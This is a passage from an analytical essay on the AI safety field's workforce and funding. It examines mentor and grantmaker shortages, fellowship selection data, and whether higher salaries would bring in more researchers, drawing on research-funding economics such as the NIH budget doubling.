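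Nicolae's second point is a good one. The problem Barnes describes is real, but money could still help, since the field can buy some additional management time, though only so much in a year. As for the COVID comparison, a software company can put a new hire to work on a well-defined product, while a research group may have nobody free to choose a project for a new hire.

*New Talent Is Coming to AI Safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One employer received 670 applications for a single post. Another routinely found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post vacant than risk a bad hire. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing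 a small team.

Employers were cautious because some applicants could not discuss the experience on their own CVs, and one organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. But five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside that community. An employer that screens this way will turn away some of the experienced people it says it needs. It is unclear how many, because most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, and people with bad experiences may have been keener to talk.

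MATS has unusually good data on whether selection works. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

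The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on a waiting list. They are the clearest cases of people whom mentors wanted but MATS had no place for, and there were half as many of them as successful applicants. Mentors may have wanted others too, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank a tenth candidate. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that mentors would have wanted to take most of the 2,077 who got no offer.

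Whether MATS chose the right 126 is a separate question. *MATS Fellow Selection* (MATS, 2026) compared application data from earlier rounds with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive rounds. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

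This is weaker support for the rejected applicants than it looks, because the ratings cover only people who got in. Height does little to predict who is best among professional basketball players, though it strongly predicts who becomes one. A test can likewise help a programme choose among 2,000 applicants even if it cannot rank the best 100. MATS could find out by admitting a few borderline applicants at random and comparing their ratings with everyone else's, though this would waste mentors' time if those applicants did badly. Until a programme tries this, it has only weak reasons for leaving places empty, because it does not know how the next applicants on its list would have done.

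Low acceptance rates don't show that fellows are getting better. Kidd wrote in 2025 that MATS had raised its bar every round, with acceptance falling from 33 per cent in 2022 to 4.3 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had obviously got worse, and that half of them could hardly explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disputed this, but agreed that many mentors now cared more about skill at running experiments than about knowledge of strategy. In the data MATS analysed the following year, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds. That supports neither claim, and it isn't conclusive because mentors may have changed their standards as fellows changed.

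The disagreement matters for the supply of mentors. A fellow who is excellent at running experiments can be useful immediately, but a mentor must also judge which experiments are worth running. If programmes select mainly for skill at running experiments, a smaller share of their fellows may become mentors. Kidd replies that most of the technical mentors whom Habryka rates highly seem to think people can learn to judge experiments on the job, though only people who are hired can learn this way.

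Some programmes are trying to waste fewer good applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examines rejection letters from 20 organisations and separates "near misses", whom a programme would have taken if it had room, from people who need more training or applied to the wrong kind of programme. Many organisations send the same letter to all these groups. ML4Good, a training programme, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach, which costs almost nothing and is particularly useful where teachers are scarce. The article also suggests that programmes pass near misses directly to one another, but its author doubts that they trust each other's judgement enough.

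### Managers, operations staff and founders

Research managers can take over some of a senior researcher's work by keeping projects on course and looking after the people doing them, which leaves the senior researcher free to choose directions. Żurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, even though a good one need not be a great researcher. This part of the mentor shortage looks easier to fix than the rest, because many people outside AI safety know how to manage.

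Operations staff are similarly scarce. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they usually want programme managers and heads of operations who understand it. Żurek found that employers mostly had to choose between juniors who cared about the mission and experienced people who didn't, and she describes the same trade-off for grantmakers. Job advertisements attract hundreds of applicants, but few meet expectations. An organisation may be unable to grow without a head of operations, so hiring one might allow it to hire several researchers.

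Fellowships do little about this shortage, because most select for research ability. University group organisers have relevant experience, but most want to become researchers, and technical jobs usually pay better. Commenters on Żurek's article doubted that suitable people were so scarce outside the field. One pointed out that environmental, labour and health movements had decades of experience building organisations, and suggested that AI safety wasn't looking in the right places.

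The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Kidd argues that AI safety gives researchers more status than founders, although one founder can create jobs for many researchers. He acknowledges that he has an interest in the conclusion and calls the post "a lot of hot takes". His growth figures do support part of his case, that something was stopping the field from employing people as fast as they came forward. When he first wrote, MATS's mentor applications were growing by 50 per cent a year, while the number of researchers at work was growing by 25 per cent.

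A lack of founders may not have been the constraint. Habryka objected that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR.AI could already take on large numbers of people, so growth alone was no reason to found new organisations. That is hard to reconcile with reports to MATS that organisations had no room for juniors, unless large organisations have more room than small ones. Habryka wanted more organisations, but only from founders with a good understanding of AI risk. He expected many other founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies from within AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that helped.

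Żurek found no solid evidence that the field had too few founders, and knew of no incubator that had reported a lack of promising ones. She guessed that more founders would help, but that the real shortage might be of support for them. A shortage of leaders would be harder to see, because when an organisation can't find a new head, a researcher may take the job out of duty, which hides the shortage and leaves less time for research.

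### AI tools and junior researchers

AI coding tools are making senior people more valuable. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build entire features on their own. Experienced engineers noticed badly designed AI code and had it corrected, while juniors tended to accept it and someone later had to rewrite it. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good questions and direct AI systems.

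A senior researcher may get more done with AI agents than with several juniors, and would not have to spend time on career advice. But the juniors might have become mentors. If each mentor in the growth example trained two juniors instead of four in three years, the number of mentors would grow by 12 per cent a year instead of 24. AI tools could also help juniors learn faster, or take over enough of mentors' routine work to let them supervise more people. Either would raise growth again. However, the employers MATS interviewed expected fewer junior jobs, with a higher standard for each.

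## Whether higher pay would bring in more researchers

An employer that can't find a senior researcher can offer more money. The online glossary Effective Altruism Concepts illustrates a talent constraint with an organisation that has ten staff and $5 million a year, and has tried for a year to hire without finding anyone suitable. An economist would ask what salary it offered. If a higher salary would attract someone suitable, the organisation either has chosen not to pay it or lacks the money to do so.

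Vipul Naik raised this objection as early as 2014, in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*. Naik called an organisation talent-constrained if it would give up enough money to hire several ordinary staff in return for one outstanding person, and asked why it didn't offer that person the money. In *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, agent18 asked much the same question of effective-altruist organisations. The question also applies to 80,000 Hours' surveys. In 2018 the median leader valued a senior hire at $3 million over three years, but presumably few of those organisations paid anyone $1 million a year.

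Naik considered several reasons why an organisation might not offer higher pay to attract the person it wants. It might have no spare cash, or that person might not exist. It might believe that anyone who insists on a high salary lacks commitment, or fear that unequal pay would damage morale. Its managers and donors might also dislike paying people a lot. Naik was sceptical of the idea that the right people don't exist, because outstanding candidates have little reason to apply to an organisation that has never advertised very high pay.

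### Why employers don't simply pay more

Two people with experience of hiring for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, replied to Naik. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, thought fairness among staff mattered most, followed by the dislike of high salaries and then a real lack of people. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's chief executive before he became a grantmaker, agreed with this order. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries and that MIRI's board had twice been right to be less timid. He also worried that effective-altruist donors preferred "martyr-ish salaries". Their experience partly supports Naik, since managers and donors can get over a dislike of high salaries.

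Fairness is a better reason not to pay more. Suppose a laboratory has 20 researchers on $200,000 each and must offer $220,000 to attract another. If everyone then expects the same pay, the new researcher costs $220,000 plus $20,000 for each of the other 20, or $620,000 a year. A laboratory that values the newcomer's work at $500,000 a year should not make the offer, even though it could honestly say in a survey that it would give up $500,000 for that person. A commenter, owencb, pointed out that this doesn't depend on anyone's sense of fairness, because staff who know what their employer will pay one person can bargain for the same.

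Money is still part of the laboratory's problem, because a donation of $620,000 a year would let it hire the researcher. The amount needed depends on how far pay has to rise. Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, estimated how pay affects the number of inventors who work for companies on the US stock market, using share-price movements to identify times when companies wanted more inventors for reasons unrelated to pay. On average, a company that cut inventors' pay by 10 per cent would lose about 26 per cent of them. If the same relationship held for the laboratory, it would need to raise pay by only about 2 per cent to attract one more researcher, who would cost roughly $280,000 including everyone else's rise.

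Lehr found that companies with small research staffs could hire without raising pay. This may not hold for safety groups, which are also small, because a senior safety researcher has far fewer close substitutes elsewhere than an ordinary inventor does.

Commitment is harder to attract with money. A commenter asked Muehlhauser whether the mathematician Terence Tao would join MIRI for $10 million a year. Muehlhauser replied that researchers need a real interest in the problem, or they end up working on whatever suits them or their careers. He knew of no star mathematician who wanted to do the work but was holding out for a high salary. Another commenter, asr, suggested that offering $300,000 instead of $200,000 might even attract worse applicants, because people without the skills would have a stronger reason to pretend to have them.

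Law firms and banks get around this, as the researcher Carl Shulman noted in the same discussion, by raising pay steeply for people who prove themselves and expecting the others to leave. A safety group could do the same, but trying out each new hire would take up a supervisor's time, which is often what the group lacks most.

Nonprofits may pay too little out of habit. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* cites an analysis of more than 27,000 US nonprofits in which chief executives' pay followed what similar-sized organisations paid and depended only modestly on performance. If salaries reflect custom, somewhat higher pay might attract many able people who now stay away. The argument about commitment has also weakened since 2014, because many more scientists now take the risks of AI seriously. Coefficient Giving recently gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman,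 a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

### How many researchers a larger budget buys

The supply elasticity of researchers is the percentage rise in their number when pay rises by one per cent. Suppose that the field spends its whole budget on salaries and pays everyone the same. Then

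budget = researchers × pay

researchers = k × pay^e

where e is the supply elasticity and k is a constant that reflects how many people want to do the work. Replacing "researchers" in the first line with the expression in the second gives

budget = k × pay^(1 + e)

so pay varies as the budget to the power 1/(1 + e), and the number of researchers varies as the budget to the power e/(1 + e). The last column of this table assumes that pay starts at $200,000.

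| Supply elasticity | Extra researchers if the budget doubles | Rise in pay if the budget doubles | Extra researchers if the budget rises sixfold | Yearly cost of each extra researcher after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | no extra researchers |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 82% | $770,000 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 145% | $480,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 283% | $290,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, each extra researcher costs almost four times the original salary, because most of the new money goes to people already doing the work. Even a sixfold rise in spending, about what Coefficient Giving expected between 2024 and 2026, would not double the number of researchers at that elasticity.

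The formula counts researchers but doesn't measure their ability, so it leaves out one of the main reasons to pay more. Higher pay might attract better researchers or persuade good ones to stay. The formula also holds only if everyone willing to work at the current salary has a job, which is untrue of junior researchers. MATS already turns away most of its applicants, so higher stipends would mostly increase the number of applicants.

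Raising pay without raising the budget has the opposite effect to the one in the table. If an organisation has filled all the posts it can afford and raises salaries by 10 per cent, it must cut about 9 per cent of the posts. The raise is worthwhile only if the people it attracts or keeps are better by enough to make up for the lost posts.

### What happened when the US government spent more

Governments have tested this on a much larger scale. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government spending on research with scientists' pay in a national household survey. Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee found that the supply of researchers responded fairly little to pay, so a significant part of any increase in spending went into higher pay rather than more research. Standard estimates of how much research the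 government gets for its money might therefore be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

The clearest effects were in fields close to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of national income. Goolsbee estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rises, which makes a general boom in engineering a less likely explanation. These numbers don't give a supply elasticity, though, because the government paid for only some of the work that physicists and engineers did.

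Goolsbee also found that when the government pushed up engineers' pay, companies without government money had to match it or do less research. Similarly, if one rich funder raised salaries at the AI safety groups it supports, groups that rely on other donors might have to find more money or lose staff.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, points out that if the total number of scientists is fixed, a grant that lets one company hire more of them must leave other companies with fewer. Romer assumed a fixed number to keep the argument simple, then looked at why higher pay might do so little to increase the real number.

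The number of engineering degrees awarded in the US was no higher in 1995 than in 1981, and the number in computer science showed no strong trend while personal computers and the internet were transforming the economy. Much of the explanation lay in universities. About 12 per cent of white students entering US universities planned to take a degree in natural science and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 per cent of graduates earned a degree in natural science and 5 per cent in engineering. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Romer suspected that science departments were happy to keep standards high and teaching loads low.

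The supply of researchers from abroad responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates US universities awarded in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000 a year. The number earned by US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

Romer concluded that the government should spend more on producing scientists, for example through training grants to universities and fellowships for graduate students, instead of only helping companies hire them. *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua, 2025) repeats Goolsbee's warning and suggests that investment in people's skills may be the most direct policy. AI safety funders already follow this advice for junior researchers, and the field now has more fellows than jobs. Producing more mentors is harder because they take years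 to train.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

The best-studied surge in research funding came between 1998 and 2003, when Congress raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which dominates American biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) puts the real increase at 76 per cent using consumer prices, or 66 per cent using the faster-rising prices of biomedical research. The number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts) grew by 18 per cent, and the number of senior life-science faculty by 13 per cent.

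If the extra money caused all of those changes and was all spent on salaries, the formula above would give a supply elasticity of 0.3 to 0.4. This is only a rough estimate. These researchers also had money from outside the NIH, so their total funding probably rose by less than 76 per cent, which would make the elasticity higher. But the number of postdocs had been growing for years and might have risen anyway, which would make it lower.

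Some of the money went into larger grants. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that between the mid-1990s and 2003 the average grant grew by 23 per cent after inflation, while the number of awards grew by 47 per cent. The paper uses surveys of 3,669 postdocs from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare careers before and during the surge in funding. Postdocs spent longer in temporary posts but did not publish significantly more overall. Foreigners with permanent residence did publish more, while US citizens mostly stayed longer in their posts.

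Freeman and Van Reenen likewise found little clear evidence that the surge increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew steadily, without a jump. They also cite a comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant, in which winning made only a small difference to publications. Paper counts are a poor measure of quality, and important results can take longer than five years, so the money may have done more good than these measures capture.

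Students seem to have responded strongly to pay. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, estimated that when biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1 per cent relative to pay in other careers open to biology and chemistry graduates, 3.4 per cent more students started graduate programmes. Earlier studies of engineers found increases of between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent. The biomedical estimate is based on only eight yearly observations and has a standard error of 1.6, so the true figure could be close to zero or above six.

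A response of 3.4 is compatible with an elasticity of 0.3 or 0.4 because the two measure different things. Blume-Kohout and Clack counted people starting their training, who are a small part of the workforce. If newcomers normally make up a tenth of all researchers each year, 3.4 per cent more of them would add only about 0.3 per cent to the total in a year, and only after they had finished training, so supply could be almost fixed for a few years. If pay stayed higher for several decades, the whole workforce could eventually grow by 3.4 per cent.

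Increases in enrolment also didn't reliably produce more scientists. Higher pay when students enrolled had no significant effect on the number of doctorates six years later, although this result rests on five observations. When the NIH supported a larger share of graduate students, a smaller share of those who enrolled then finished within six years. Blume-Kohout and Clack suggest that universities may have admitted weaker students to fill the extra places, though some students may have left early for good jobs or only wanted a master's degree. Job growth when students enrolled better predicted how many finished.

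The surge then stopped, and by 2007 the NIH budget was 6.6 per cent lower in real terms than in 2004. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new grants rose by 18 per cent while the number awarded fell by 20 per cent, so the success rate dropped from 24 to 16 per cent. This badly hurt young scientists who had trained during the boom and now had to compete for fewer openings.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a model economists normally use for investment in machinery. Each year's workforce is last year's, minus the people who leave, plus newcomers. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses a tenth of its workforce each year, and grows by 200 a year to reach 2,000 in five years. It needs 300 newcomers in the first year and 380 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 200 a year to replace those who leave, so openings fall by almost half even though nobody has cut the budget.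 If the same growth is spread over ten years, openings peak at 290, and the fall to 200 is much smaller.

AI safety is growing faster than biomedicine did and depends on fewer funders. Coefficient Giving expects more donors to arrive, which would soften a similar fall in funding, but FTX's collapse showed how quickly a large funder can disappear.

### Competing with AI companies

These studies measure the supply of scientists in a whole country, but a small field can also recruit from neighbouring fields. Technical AI safety organisations have roughly 620 people, a tiny fraction of the world's machine-learning researchers, many of whom already have most of the skills they would need. Higher pay could therefore bring in experienced people within months, without waiting for students to graduate. This suggests that supply is much more elastic than the NIH figures imply. But the US had plenty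 of other engineers in the 1980s, and too few of them moved into aeronautics to stop pay from rising there.

The same researchers can work for AI companies, which pay far more than nonprofits can. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) roughly estimates that postdocs in AI earn about $50,000 a year, most researchers at the leading companies about $1 million, and a few stars more than $30 million. The nonprofit METR advertised a research job at $250,000 to $450,000 in 2026 (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*), and in spring 2025 it was offering senior machine-learning researchers $276,000 to $420,000. Even at the top of the 2026 range, a typical researcher from a leading AI company would give up more than half their pay.

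AI companies also employ safety researchers, so someone who wants to work on safety doesn't necessarily have to give up a company salary. When a nonprofit hires from a company's safety team, the field doesn't gain a researcher, although the person's work may be more valuable if it involves checking what companies do. The field does gain one when the person hired was previously making models more capable.

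Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries "to compete for top talent", so Naik's suggestion that funders irrationally dislike high salaries no longer applies to it. It also thinks many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Coefficient Giving still reports a shortage of people, but many of the larger grants are only a few months old, so the shortage doesn't show that higher pay has failed.

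One of those grants gives an early hint of how much of the money will go into higher pay. Coefficient Giving has granted Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four. That is at least 2.7 times as much per year, and Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity. If it succeeds, little of the increase will have gone to higher salaries. But one organisation can grow quickly by hiring from others, so its success would be weak evidence that the whole field could triple in size.

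Higher pay makes most sense for people who could supervise others straight away. In the earlier example of a field with 100 mentors, a mentor and five juniors cost an average of $175,000 per person. If the field had to pay a new mentor $1 million instead of $300,000 to leave an AI company, the average would rise to about $290,000. That is expensive but affordable for a well-funded group, and there are enough juniors to fill the places.

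The cost per person gained is much higher if the existing mentors must get the same raise. Raising all 100 to $1 million would cost $70 million a year. If that attracted ten more mentors, they and their 50 juniors would cost another $17.5 million, bringing the total to almost $1.5 million a year for each person gained. The case for using higher pay to get more mentors therefore depends less on what AI companies pay than on whether safety groups can pay a few people much more than their colleagues.

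## Grantmakers and the capacity to choose projects

A safety group that wants to pay higher salaries usually has to convince a grantmaker. Grantmakers decide whether to recommend an application to senior colleagues, and they often change the project too. They might ask the applicant to propose a bigger budget, drop a weak part of the plan, or hold back the second half of the money until the first half has produced something. Funders call this passive grantmaking because the applicant approaches the funder.

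In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field is missing and what kind of organisation could provide it, then looks for a founder. Muehlhauser wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors. Fellows in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a training stream for grantmakers, interview outside experts about possible projects and pitch neglected work to people who might take it on. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications and renewals. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving advertised for recruiters solely to help its grantmakers find founders.

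Some grants fall between the two. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the funder's technical team, writes that the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to plan something bigger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

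### Why funders say they need more grantmakers

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that there were 30 to 60 grantmakers, in full-time equivalents, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. The estimate rises to 70 to 90 when it includes programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. If the narrower group directs $1 billion a year, each member is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

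In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving's announcement of the same hiring round gives a lower figure, an average of "$10M+" a year per grantmaker, though it says many directed over $50 million in their first year. The average covers biosecurity as well as AI, which may explain some of the difference.

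These sums overstate what a new grantmaker adds. Someone else would have recommended some of the grants, and unspent money is still available the following year. Suppose a new hire moves $30 million, half of it in renewals that a colleague would have handled. The other $15 million would have gone unspent for a year. If a year's delay makes a grant a fifth less valuable, the hire has added about as much as a $3 million donation would. That is still many times a grantmaker's salary. If the funder is just as short of staff the next year, the money goes unspent for longer and the loss grows.

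The need may also grow. Muehlhauser expects dozens of philanthropists to try to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic, whose employees are likely to be among the new donors, has since gone public.

Coefficient Giving has had trouble filling grantmaking jobs. When it offered Mendel a post, no other candidate was left. The technical team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather do research. In May 2026 Muehlhauser's team extended its deadline because too few people had applied. The following month a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient Giving reported over 1,500 applications, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary. The round covered ten or more posts on five teams, and a high rejection rate is again weak evidence against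 a shortage. But Coefficient Giving is partly responsible for this resentment, because it had encouraged unsure candidates to apply.

Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up when its first choice turned it down. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that the runner-up is often below its hiring bar and managers have too little time to take a chance. Rahman suggested hiring more managers. Hazell agrees that people who can manage grantmakers are much scarcer than bright junior candidates, and thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

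The shortage of grantmakers therefore has some of the same causes as the shortage of mentors, but it seems easier to fix. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in about the same time. Żurek guesses that faster growth might lower quality, though no funder has said so. Muehlhauser has hired people straight out of university who were soon directing large sums, whereas a research mentor needs years of experience. But one commenter pointed out that the recent graduates he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

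### The same argument in 2019

Toon Alfrink made a similar argument seven years earlier in *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), asking why the effective altruism movement, with billions of dollars and plenty of people looking for work, wasn't producing more organisations. Alfrink estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could put the money and people to use, and suspected that grantmakers partly thought these weren't good enough and partly didn't have time to check.

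Alfrink's evidence was two anecdotes. One applicant reached the interview stage with a funder that then admitted it lacked the expertise to judge the project and relied heavily on references. Another approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and at one point admitted it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

Grantmakers who replied agreed only in part. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and could have spent more time on them. The fund accepted about a quarter, and about half were clearly not good enough. A year later it still received only about 12 applications a round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought "vetting" wasn't quite the right word. Funders had already made the easy grants, and the remaining projects often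 needed a clearer idea, a different focus or a better team, which took up grantmakers' time.

Another commenter argued that new grantmakers would help less than people expected. To judge an ambitious AI alignment project, a grantmaker often has to ask one of a few senior experts, who are busy with other work. This could still be a problem. A funder can double its staff in a year, but if all the new grantmakers consult the same researchers, those researchers will have less time to supervise junior researchers.

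Whether Coefficient Giving has enough grantmakers depends on how good it wants its grants to be and how sure it wants to be about them, because higher standards require more checking. This point also came up in the discussion, and funders tend to leave it out when they appeal for staff.

### The team that tripled in size

The closest thing to a test of the claim comes from Mendel's team. Mendel wrote in November 2025 that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that it thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Its grants came to $40 million in 2024 and were on course to pass $140 million in 2025, but it still had only three grant investigators. *How to Actually Spend Billions on AI Safety* (2026) credits Mendel's statement to Hazell, which could make it look as if two grantmakers had reached the same conclusion independently,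 but Mendel is the only original source.

If Mendel is right, the team was far from running out of good projects at $40 million a year. This would count against the view that a shortage of research directions is the main constraint. But the evidence is weak, because the team was judging its own grants in a post meant to attract applicants. Most of the new grants were also less than a year old, which was too recent to judge the value of the research.

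There was no comparison group either, so nobody knows how much the team would have given in 2025 with its old staff. Coefficient Giving might have decided to spend more and then hired people to do it, or more good researchers might have applied that year. As a rough comparison, subtracting the technical team's grants from Coefficient Giving's AI safety totals leaves about $128 million in 2024 and $211 million in 2025, a rise of 65 per cent. If the technical team's grants had grown at that rate, it would have given about $66 million in 2025, less than half of what it did give. This fits Mendel's account, but the other teams may have hired people too, and the two sets of figures may not count grants in the same way.

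One of Mendel's colleagues explained in the comments how more staff could keep quality from falling. Mendel knew more than the rest of the team about theory and interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. He could therefore judge proposals in those areas faster, defend unusual ones to senior staff, and suggest projects nobody else would have thought of. The colleague believed the team would have made fewer and worse grants in those areas without him. On this view, a new specialist opens up areas the team had neglected, rather than only working through weaker applications from the same pool.

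This only works if the specialist has good judgement. Another commenter, who had criticised Coefficient Giving and then talked to its staff, thought that most of its grantmakers didn't understand the hard parts of alignment, and guessed that one who did could roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. If so, tripling the staff again might not help much if the new hires think like the present ones.

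Coefficient Giving could test whether quality held up by asking outside researchers to rate the results of its 2024 and 2025 grants without telling them which year each grant came from. It could also track applicants it narrowly rejected. If those applicants did as well as the ones it funded, its grantmakers' judgement would be adding less value than it believes.

### Temporary evaluators

Muehlhauser also answered Alexander's question about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary grantmakers. He said his own team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and on finding founders, whereas the fund, as far as he knew, only responds to applications. He hadn't heard of many of its latest grantees, and he doubted some of the grants because of things he knew.

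Alexander's five organisations were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Julia Wise pointed out that almost all of them had received money from Coefficient Giving, most within the past year. This makes them weak evidence that grantmakers overlook good groups, though they may well have been able to use more money than they received.

Muehlhauser's answer explains why his team can't use temporary staff to find founders, but not why it can't use them to assess applications. Hazell's team had an open call for AI governance proposals, which Coefficient Giving closed to free staff for active work. Closing it could mean missing good projects. When Coefficient Giving ran an open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, it reported a surprising number of good applications and awarded about $13 million, far more than planned. Nobody knows what the AI governance call would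 have brought in if it had stayed open.

A commenter, David T, noted that other fields commonly pay outside experts to review applications part-time. Several people suggested something similar for AI safety. Peter Slattery proposed letting many people make very small grants and giving bigger budgets to those who chose well. The critic of Mendel's team sent the team about ten names, and found that many of them didn't want to leave research but would gladly distribute some money alongside it.

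One reason Hazell gives for caution is that a manager can review a junior researcher's work before anyone relies on it, but can't easily tell whether a junior grantmaker has misjudged a project. That is a good reason not to let a newcomer decide on $10 million, but a much weaker one when the grant is $50,000 and a mistake would do little harm beyond losing the money.

### Counting workers per grantmaker

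Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field was short of grantmakers. Extrapolating the growth in an earlier estimate, he calculated that about 1,400 people would be working full-time on AI safety in 2026, or 28 for each of the roughly 50 grantmakers. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker handles fewer than three organisations, many of which need only a grant renewal. The actual workload is smaller still, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

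A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the ratio should instead use the number of people who *could* work on AI safety if someone funded them. Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He argued that the original ratio must matter to some extent, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everybody would agree that some grantmakers should do something else.

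The amount of money supports the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's view. $1 billion divided among 1,400 workers would be about $710,000 each, and considerably more if divided only among those who depend on grants. Salaries for existing staff can't use up that much, so funders have to find new people and projects, or pay for expensive things such as computing power. This is much more work than renewing grants to three organisations.

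Abramovitch also objected that if there is more money than there are projects, perhaps grantmakers should run projects themselves. Aaron Scher made the same argument more systematically, by asking how useful grantmakers are when money and strong applicants are each either plentiful or scarce. With plenty of strong applicants and little money, a few grantmakers are needed to choose between them. With plenty of both, a funder can say yes to most people, although it may want more staff to handle the volume and avoid harmful projects. Scher thought the field actually had a lot of money and few obviously strong applicants.

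In that position, more grantmakers help only if they can create good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. Scher suspected this is very hard and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence that grantmakers can do it. Another commenter, Buhl, who had worked on helping new organisations get started, thought it was usually better to found one yourself than to get other people to found a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and people talented enough to carry it out are often already doing something just as useful.

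Hazell regularly saw good proposals wait, which suggests that Scher is too pessimistic about applicants. But Muehlhauser says that his team gets no good applications for many of the things it most wants. Both accounts can be true if good proposals are common in some areas and missing in others. More staff would then clearly help in the areas with good proposals, but the case for active grantmaking rests mostly on success stories such as Theorem. A funder that headhunts 20 founders will probably have a few successes to report, and Coefficient Giving hasn't published how many of its attempts failed.

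### How carefully to check a project

Buhl also asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly. This differs from lowering the funding bar, because a funder can still look for equally good projects while accepting more uncertainty about whether it has found them.

An invented example shows when this makes sense. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a grantmaker can check either 100 thoroughly or 200 quickly in a year. With thorough checks, the grantmaker approves 90 per cent of the good proposals and 10 per cent of the bad ones. With quick checks, those figures are 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

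| | Thorough checks | Quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals checked | 100 | 200 |
| Good projects funded | 45 | 80 |
| Bad projects funded | 5 | 20 |
| Net value if a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good | 40 | 60 |
| Net value if a bad project does four times as much harm | 25 | 0 |

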